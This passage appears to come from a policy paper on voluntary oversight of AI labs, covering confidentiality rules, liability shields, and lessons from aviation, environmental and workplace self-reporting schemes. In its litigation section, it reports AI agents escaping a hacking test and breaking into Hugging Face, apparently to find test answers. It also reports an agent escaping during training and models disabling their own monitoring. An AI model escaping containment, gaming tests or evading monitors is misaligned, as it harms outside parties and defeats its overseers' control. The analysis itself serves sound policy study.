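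Labs would accept that condition only if they had no easier way to get immunity. Under the Senate bill, a written notice would be enough, and the Justice Department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The department could not pass the notice to officials who oversee AI safety, and the public could not request it.

The most useful access in Amodei's plan needs no antitrust immunity. His first step is to place independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Holland & Knight note that this requires no coordination between competitors, and Anthropic has committed to it on its own.

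## Confidentiality in return for access

An evaluator with an employee's access to an AI lab can read test results, security plans and internal messages that the lab wants to keep private. If these were disclosed, rivals could copy the lab's methods, journalists could report embarrassing details, an injured person's lawyer could use a warning that managers had ignored, and another agency could open an investigation. The state can therefore offer confidentiality as a form of relief. But a rule against publishing a document may not keep it out of court, and a regulator can still act on what it reads even if the document is protected from both publication and use in court.

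### Secrecy from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 of the Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. From 1974, many courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

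A dispute over nuclear safety reports loosened this test. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, gave reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not release them without its consent, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*. When campaigners asked for copies, the NRC refused, arguing that publication would make it harder to get such information from INPO. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* notes, so the concern was plausible, but an earlier panel of judges had found too little evidence for it. In 1992 the full appeals court made that evidence unnecessary by holding that Exemption 4 covers any business information a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish.

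The Justice Department's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explains which submissions counted as voluntary. Reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations counted because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have demanded them but never had, while reports that a company had to file after joining an optional scheme did not. Under that rule, a lab in an optional audit scheme would have had weaker protection than one that sent the government the same documents without being required to.

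In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court removed this difference between voluntary and compulsory reports. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department for each store's yearly food stamp sales. The trial judge ordered their release because the harm to stores, though real, would not be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed the order, holding that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for the two kinds of report.

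The government can now offer an AI lab much the same secrecy whether the lab volunteers its test results or the law requires it to submit them, which weakens one argument for keeping oversight optional.

Officials can also decide in advance what stays secret. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information loses its confidential character if the agency told companies beforehand that it would be published. The Commerce Department could announce that it will publish each audit's conclusions and the number of unresolved problems, but not instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. The Supreme Court left open whether information needs a promise of secrecy to count as confidential, so Congress would do better to require publication by statute.

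### Secrecy from courts

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act does little to keep a developer's information from people suing it, because they can ask a judge to order the developer to hand over its own copy. Banks have somewhat more protection. Under the bank examination privilege, regulators can resist giving litigants their examiners' opinions and recommendations. The privilege belongs to the regulator and generally does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause.

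A separate federal statute lets a bank show its regulator confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. AI labs have no general equivalent, and most federal appeals courts hold that a company gives up this right when it shows such advice to the government. A lab's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep their analysis of an accident from government inspectors.

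Congress created stronger protection in 2002 for information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids. If a company voluntarily submits information to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protected status, the department must withhold it from the public. No agency or claimant can use the submission directly in a civil case without the company's written consent, if the company submitted it in good faith. They can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently. A lab's report that its model can attack power stations might qualify, but a report that a model deceives its testers probably would not.

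Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that, without reliable confidentiality protection, fear of litigation leads companies to limit what investigators write down and whom they tell. An AI developer could respond similarly to audits. It might satisfy the auditor in conversation and leave no written record for the next auditor to check.

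### Secrecy from enforcement staff

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a hacker's internet address, with each other or the government. It also exempts what they share from public-records laws. Under the text published by GovInfo, federal, state and local governments may not use the shared information "to regulate, including an enforcement action," a company's lawful activities, except to inform rules on cybersecurity.

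Suppose Congress copied this restriction into an AI law that also let the Commerce Department suspend a model inside a lab, as the FRONTIER Act would. A lab then reports that a model it uses to write code has twice switched off its own monitoring. Running the model is legal and the report is the only evidence, so officials could not use it to order a suspension. They could still warn other labs and ask this one to stop. If they sent an inspector, the lab could argue that the inspection also relied on the protected report. Officials could act at once if an employee gave them the same information.

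The 2015 Act lets agencies use shared information to prevent a specific threat of death or serious injury, but it probably would not let them issue an order against the company that shared it. An AI law could avoid this problem by letting officials use a lab's report to stop a danger but not to fine the lab over that danger. A lab would still be somewhat reluctant to report, because a suspension could reduce its income.

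Aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days.

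The 2015 Act's future is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media companies. That dispute has little to do with cybersecurity, so a lab relying on a temporary promise of secrecy could lose that protection for unrelated reasons.

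### What the AI texts promise

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal models, and whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, it must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. The exemption does not stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own records, or the attorney general from acting on a report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar exemption.

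Under the text of SB 813 reproduced by GovBuddy, an independent verification organization can redact its annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions in any published version and keep the original for five years. But the wording covers the documents that the organization "provides" to the agency and the legislature, so the state might receive a redacted copy, and the law gives it no explicit right to demand the original. This matters less because the reports describe the organization's methods and funding, not its findings about particular labs. If lawmakers later make audits compulsory, they should not copy this clause.

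The 2026 federal proposals differ most over which officials may use the information. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June House draft would have extended the 2015 cyber-sharing act through fiscal 2035, which would also have extended the act's limit on regulatory use. The Senate bill on joint safety delays would let the Justice Department use a lab's notice only to decide whether to challenge the delay. Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act would connect what the government learns about a lab to a power to act on it, by sending auditors' reports to the department that could suspend the model.

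Much less is known about the voluntary agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some labs' models. The government announced the first of them in August 2024, naming the companies and describing the purpose, but did not release the contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether a lab can veto publication of test results, or whether the centre may pass a worrying result to an agency with enforcement powers. The government has since published some results.

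| Protection | From the public | From courts | From enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4 | Agencies may withhold | None | None |
| Bank examination rules | Strong | Partial, mainly for examiners' opinions | None |
| Infrastructure information, 2002 | Strong | No direct use in civil cases without consent | Limited, but criminal investigators can use it |
| Cyber-sharing act, 2015 | Strong | Protects the act of sharing | No use to regulate lawful activity |
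| Aviation reports to NASA | Names removed | Little left that identifies anyone | No use, except for accidents and crimes |
| SB 53 reports | Exempt from records requests | None | None |

### Does protection bring in more reports?

The most striking evidence comes from Denmark. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment unless they had been grossly negligent or an accident had followed. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase surely came mostly from controllers reporting more of their mistakes. But the law made several changes at once, and one of them was to make failing to report an offence, so confidentiality and protection from punishment cannot account for the whole increase.

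In the United States, NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme collects roughly 100,000 reports a year. Its history suggests that who receives them matters. The FAA started the scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. Keeping reports out of court seems less important. After a 2006 crash in Kentucky, a federal judge refused to shield reports that an airline's pilots had filed under a separate voluntary programme, but such programmes continued.

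The evidence on companies is less encouraging. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the volume of threat information shared through the government's automated system fell by over 90% between 2020 and 2022, though the 2015 Act's protections had not changed. A major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns. When the Act lapsed in 2025, sharing did not collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads a threat-sharing group of companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. Temporary renewals make this a poor test, since companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection.

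Danish controllers and American pilots could lose their jobs or licences, and that fear dominated their decision about whether to report until a promise of protection removed it. A large company also weighs many other things, such as staff time, its reputation and whether it gets anything useful in return. An AI law might therefore lead to more candid reports if it protected the engineer who reports a problem rather than her employer. The law could protect her job while leaving the regulator free to suspend the model.

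Congress has also decided that voluntary sharing is not enough for serious cyberattacks. Under a 2022 law, companies in critical sectors will have to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was under White House review in October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The same law keeps the reports out of public records and restricts their use in court and by regulators. Lawmakers can therefore pair mandatory reporting with confidentiality, which can make the duty easier to accept.

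### Who checks the overseer?

The case for secrecy is strongest when publication would help an attacker. A report that explains how to get a model to design a pathogen should stay secret even if the lab doesn't ask for secrecy. The case is weaker for a report that a lab skipped its own tests, since publishing it would mainly embarrass the lab and perhaps reduce its sales.

The first objection to confidentiality is that it makes the overseer hard to judge. Silicon Valley Bank's customers did not know about its 31 open warnings, because banks generally cannot disclose what examiners tell them. Neither customers nor investors could press the bank to fix the problems or ask why its supervisors were taking so long. Bank regulators can reasonably reply that publishing the warnings might have started the run sooner. An AI developer faces less of that danger, because its customers can leave but cannot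 withdraw in two days the money it needs to survive. Secrecy about unresolved findings is therefore harder to justify for AI developers than for banks.

Removing names, as NASA does, would not work as well for AI, because there are tens of thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train frontier models. If California reports that an unnamed developer lost control of a model during a security test, readers will be able to narrow it down to a few companies. The office must then either let them guess or leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

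A law could instead make secrecy expire by requiring the regulator to release each report after two years unless an official explained in writing why it was still sensitive. Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards is dangerous while the weakness can still be exploited, but much less so once every developer has fixed it. Until a report was released, an inspector general outside the agency could have full access to it, as the 2002 infrastructure law lets Congress and its audit office see protected submissions. The AI law could also require the inspector general to tell the public how many serious warnings the regulator had received and how many it had acted on.

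## What developers stand to lose in court, and whether a shield attracts them

Developers want secrecy partly because plaintiffs can use their records against them in court. How much oversight they would accept in return for protection from lawsuits depends on how much those lawsuits are likely to cost. By late 2026, AI companies faced claims over harms ranging from a single death to cyberattacks by an unreleased model. The liability shields that lawmakers have proposed would stop few of these claims.

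### Claims over books, deaths and advertising

The largest payment so far concerned copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. A liability shield for AI safety would not have covered these claims, because copyright claims come from a separate federal statute.

Most of the injury claims concern chatbots. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes suits against OpenAI over suicides, a murder in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University and an alleged plot to poison a husband. In October 2026 lawyers filed three more, one over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Settlement amounts are mostly secret. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled several similar suits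 in January 2026 without disclosing the terms.

State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the whole community (Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety may be the best guide to what such cases could cost (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), but it may overstate OpenAI's exposure because Meta had been selling to families for much longer.

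### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, AI agents running on those models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators at Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days and believe the agents were looking for the test's answers. The agents opened five datasets that seemed related to such tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' material. OpenAI said the main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

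The known damage was small, and a claim for investigation and repairs might come to a few million dollars. The case matters because a developer's own test of an unreleased model harmed an outside company, without any misuse by a customer.

California sued OpenAI in November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, which also covers misleading statements. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears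 to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a million Californians who had read misleading safety promises, the penalty would be $5 billion. California courts have counted violations broadly before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

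The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could cost more than the fines. The state cites an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

The case also shows how much a state can learn by compelling disclosure. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on OpenAI in late September. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated. Even so, the investigation found three times as many incidents as the public count. A judge can order much fuller disclosure as the case proceeds, though it would mostly cover past events and might come years later.

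In a settlement, California could drop its claims if OpenAI admitted outside inspectors. That would also trade relief for oversight, but the relief would cover only past harm. The FTC made a similar deal with Facebook in 2019, when the company paid $5 billion and accepted an independent assessor of its privacy practices.

### Duty, causation, misuse and products

A company generally owes reasonable care to people its activities could foreseeably injure. California relies partly on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered hacking, made over nearly a decade, to show that the company could foresee the attack. The state also cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could disable its monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that publishes research on its models' dangers therefore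 makes it easier to prove that it should have foreseen them.

Even a careless company may owe nothing for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover it in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If an AI agent took a payment company offline for a week, shops that lost sales might also be unable to recover their losses in negligence.

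Claimants must also show that the model caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, say ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and argues that if his death can be attributed to any cause, his own misuse of the product was part of it. A jury would have to decide what he would have done without the chatbot, and the transcripts are only partial evidence of that.

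When someone else commits a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible. That argument tends to fail if the developer's conduct was careless precisely because it risked such a crime. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University says ChatGPT should have recognised the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI knew that its model often missed such threats, and weaker if the accused gunman asked only questions that anyone might ask.

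Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, but if they choose to, some claimants could win without proving carelessness.

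### When the harm is bigger than the company

Liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a developer with $130 billion faces a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an average of $500 million a year. But even if the developer is liable for any catastrophe it causes, it can lose only $130 billion. Halving the chance would save it an average of $65 million a year, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

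Shavell showed that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if a catastrophe happens anyway. Spending $100 million on the precaution avoids an average bill of $130 million, so the developer has a financial reason to take it. This depends on courts knowing which precautions a careful company would take, and independent audits could help them decide.

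How much a leading developer could pay is uncertain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of Anthropic's filing to go public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Claimants could in principle go after the whole business, but it might be worth much less after a catastrophe.

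The table separates ordinary claims from rare ones. Its figures are invented, and they assume that the developer can pay at most $130 billion and has to pay in half of all cases.

| Type of harm | How often | Harm each time | Average harm a year | Developer's average payment a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to users | 100 a year | $3 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| Large cyberattack | 2% chance a year | $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
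| Catastrophe | 0.1% chance a year | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $65 million |

Catastrophes account for two-thirds of the harm but only about a fifth of the payments. If deep oversight cost the developer $100 million a year, a shield against catastrophe claims alone would be worth less than that. Adding large cyberattacks would raise the shield's value to $165 million a year, and the developer might accept the oversight in exchange. If claimants could collect up to $1 trillion, the catastrophe shield alone would be worth $500 million a year, so whether the developer would accept the trade depends heavily on what the company would be worth after a disaster.

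The three payments total $315 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so the payments would be about 1% of a year's revenue at that rate. Some managers would pay more than the averages suggest, though, because they could lose their jobs over a single $10 billion judgment.

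Developers would normally insure against such losses, but insurers are becoming more cautious. Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy. These clauses mostly affect companies that use AI, but they also matter to developers, because a victim who could not recover damages from an uninsured user has more reason to sue the company that built the model.

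### Shields in return for published documents

Two bills offered developers a shield without asking them to let anyone inside.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on its AI while serving a client and the AI makes a mistake. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how a model performed in tests, and a specification of how it is meant to behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. A developer that was reckless or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection. The professional would remain liable for malpractice.

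Developers could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety in these documents, but they would have to justify doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, had advised Lummis's office, supported the emphasis on transparency but pointed out that a company could keep its specification secret and accept the liability. The bill would then draw the least disclosure from the company with the most to hide. It has not become law and will lapse in January 2027.

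Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, offered a much larger shield in return for a similar kind of document. It covered developers of models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. They would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports on its website.

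The bill would have removed liability for the largest harms, where the judgment-proof problem already makes it weakest. A developer that negligently contributed to a terrorist attack could still have been sued if the attack had 50 victims, but would have owed nothing if it had 150. In return, the state would have received documents that large developers already had to publish in California.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, objecting that transparency should not excuse companies from accountability. The bill did not become law, and in May Illinois legislators instead passed their audit requirement, which both companies supported. So OpenAI was willing to accept audits even after the state had declined to give it the shield.

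### The SAFETY Act: an optional shield that companies use

A voluntary liability shield for American security companies has existed since 2002. After the September 11 attacks, makers of products such as bomb detectors feared that a failure during another attack would bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act. Companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which offers two levels of protection.

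A company that wins "designation" can owe no more in damages than the amount of liability insurance the department requires it to carry. It faces no punitive damages, and claimants must sue in federal court. If the department required $50 million of insurance and a terrorist attack caused $2 billion of damage, the company would owe at most $50 million. "Certification" adds a presumption that the company has a complete defence. Claimants can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application. Both protections apply only when the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that an attack was an act of terrorism.

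For designation, the department considers whether the technology works, how large the potential liability is and whether the company would hold it back without protection. For certification it also reviews the design and checks that the product performs as intended and is safe to use. Officials rely mainly on test results, safety analyses and other documents the company supplies, and aim to decide within about four months. This involves more scrutiny than SB 3444, since an official can refuse the application, but far less than having an inspector inside the company.

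The department has granted roughly a thousand approvals, for products and services including screening equipment, security services and the protection of sports stadiums. So companies will volunteer for review when the shield covers a risk they fear. The approvals do not show that companies would volunteer to give deep access, because the department asks for less. Approval also helps sales, since buyers can treat it as a sign of quality, and some applicants probably wanted the sales benefit more than the legal protection.

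Courts have rarely tested the shield. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM Resorts sued more than a thousand victims, asking judges to declare that the Act protected it because its security contractor was certified. The department had not found that the shooting was terrorism. Although MGM's claim to the shield was plausible, it settled for $800 million before any court decided the question, perhaps partly because suing victims had damaged its reputation.

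### Is the exposure large enough to buy access?

Those who think a shield would attract developers can point to the number of lawsuits, the sums that Meta paid and the insurers' new exclusions. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it values protection, at least when it has to give little in return. Skeptics can respond that developers can absorb these costs. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over books and then raised far more from investors, and industry groups opposed SB 813 even though it would have shielded them.

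Both views leave out a more basic problem, which is that most of the exposure developers now face lies outside the shields on offer:

| Claim | Ball's safe harbor | SB 813, March 2025 | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suicide after talking to a chatbot | Arguable | Yes, if the model was certified | No | No |
| A customer's cyberattack causing $100 million of damage | Yes | Yes for property damage, if the model was certified | No | No, too small |
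| A break-in by an unreleased model | No | No, unless the model was certified | No | No, too small |
| A state's suit over misleading safety claims | No | No | No | No |

A legislature could make the offer more attractive by covering more of these claims. But a shield against chatbot injury claims would take compensation from families in exchange for inspections aimed mostly at other dangers. A shield against state suits would remove the legal tool that uncovered OpenAI's unreported incidents. And protecting developers when their internal models harm outsiders would weaken their reason to contain those models, just as inspectors began examining them.

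A narrower protection might work better. A law could keep a developer's reports to inspectors out of evidence in injury cases, much as the 2002 infrastructure law does with companies' submissions, while still letting injured people bring their claims. This protection alone probably wouldn't persuade a developer to admit inspectors, so it would be more useful as part of a law that requires access.

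## Who would join an optional scheme, and who would be shut out

Protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developer that expects to pay out the most, which may be the least careful one. An optional scheme can therefore attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. It can also fail to attract companies its designers want, because those companies have something to hide or cannot afford the audits.

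### A rule for joining

A company that considers only money will join if the relief is worth more than the cost of complying plus the expected cost of what overseers may find. That expected cost is the chance of a serious finding multiplied by its cost in repairs, delayed releases and lost customers.

Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are deciding whether to join. The shield would save the careful lab $60 million a year in payments to claimants and the careless one $200 million. Inspectors with deep access have a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs the careful lab $100 million, and an 80% chance of finding problems that cost the careless lab $400 million. An auditor who reads only what the labs publish has a 1% chance of finding such problems at the careful lab and a 2% chance at the careless one. These figures are invented, and the table gives the results in millions of dollars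 a year.

| Oversight and lab | Value of relief | Cost of complying | Expected cost of findings | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, careful lab | 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Deep, careless lab | 200 | 80 | 320 | −200 |
| Shallow, careful lab | 60 | 5 | 1 | 54 |
| Shallow, careless lab | 200 | 5 | 8 | 187 |

If oversight is deep, only the careful lab joins. The scheme still has some value, because customers and insurers can treat membership as a sign of care, and people injured by the careless lab can still sue it. But inspectors never visit the careless lab, which needs them most. If oversight is shallow, both labs join, and the careless one gains over three times as much as the careful one. People it injures lose their claims, and the state learns almost nothing about it.

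A more generous shield would not persuade the careless lab to join the deep scheme. The lab would need benefits worth more than $400 million, and immunity would save it at most the $200 million it expects to pay. The rest would have to come from another benefit, such as access to government contracts.

The rule depends on labs knowing how careless they are. An overconfident lab might join a deep scheme and be surprised by what inspectors find, which would be good for the public.

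### Chemical companies that checked themselves

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, partly because the deadly accident at Bhopal, India, had damaged the industry's reputation. Companies promised to follow over 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste. They assessed their own progress each year with no outside check, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

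In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, by following about 1,500 companies with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions that facilities must report to the government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then cut their pollution no faster than nonmembers.

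This looks like the shallow scheme in the example, but it is weak evidence that dirty companies joined to hide. The association required every member to take part, including those that had joined before the programme began, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join afterwards. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. In some estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies.

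The firmer finding is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry's emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so companies had other reasons to clean up, although the programme may have pushed non-members to do so too.

The association later replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that voluntary programmes work better when members face an outside threat and third parties check what they do.

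### Companies that confess to small violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and fixes it within 60 days can avoid the "gravity" part of the fine, which reflects how serious the violation was. It must still pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule.

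*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported under this policy with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. One telephone company, GTE, reported 511 violations for not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

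Pfaff and Sanchirico explain when a company would report its own violation to the EPA. Let F be the whole fine, x the share that the EPA forgives if the company reports, and p the chance that the EPA would discover the violation anyway. A company that stays silent expects to pay pF, and one that reports pays (1 − x)F, so reporting is cheaper when p is greater than 1 − x. GTE had about 98% of its fine forgiven, so reporting made sense if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2%. A factory that had saved a lot of money by dumping waste might have only 40% forgiven, and would report only if it thought the chance was above 60%.

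The size of the fine doesn't affect the comparison, so higher fines alone would not lead to more confessions of serious violations. More inspections would, because they raise the chance of being caught. The policy also excludes violations that may cause serious harm, which probably explains part of the pattern. An AI lab offered similar terms might readily admit to filing a report late. If it had saved months by skipping a test for dangerous abilities, it would probably keep quiet unless it expected someone to find out.

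Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found evidence that that threat matters. In *Turning Themselves In*, they report that facilities were more likely to confess if the government had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. State laws granting immunity to companies that confessed seemed to help somewhat. Laws that kept companies' audits out of court had no detectable effect, which is a reason to doubt that similar protection would persuade AI labs to come forward.

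Another study, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections encouraged companies to report their own violations. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. Regulators had already paid attention to the second group, so the comparison may hide some of the effect of inspections.

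Self-reporting can still help identify well-run companies. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their environmental performance, while regulators moved enforcement effort elsewhere. But a working paper by Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with poor records. A regulator could therefore limit relief to companies with good records, although most AI labs have short track records.

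### Workplaces excused from inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. To qualify, a workplace must have low injury rates for its industry and pass an on-site review by three to five people that takes about four days. Workplaces that qualify are exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still investigates deaths, serious injuries and workers' complaints. It reviews the best-rated sites again only every three to five years.

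The number of sites in OSHA's voluntary programme doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents. Another kept its top rating after inspectors found seven serious violations connected to a death.

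GAO also found that 12% of sites had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 when the average was 2.4. For 35% of the sampled sites with usable data, the rates companies had reported did not match those OSHA noted on its visits.

Four years later, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found much the same problem. It reported that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or safety citations. In a sample of reported rates, 60% differed from the original records by more than half, according to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so the figure may not hold for the whole programme. OSHA accepted the recommendations but said that most sites had exemplary safety systems.

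Most sites in OSHA's voluntary programme may be as safe as the agency says, since members' average injury rates were about half those of their industries. But sites needed low rates to join, and OSHA had not compared them with similar workplaces outside the programme, so nobody could tell whether membership made workers safer. Some employees told GAO that managers used the low-rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. An AI scheme that excused labs from outside testing if they reported few incidents would likewise tempt managers to discourage reporting.

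OSHA's national office gave each region a yearly target for new members of its optional scheme, while some regional officials said they lacked the resources to expand. A regulator that wants such a scheme to grow has a reason to admit doubtful applicants and keep them. Because members were rewarded with fewer visits, OSHA saw less of a workplace after it joined.

### Who picks the auditor?

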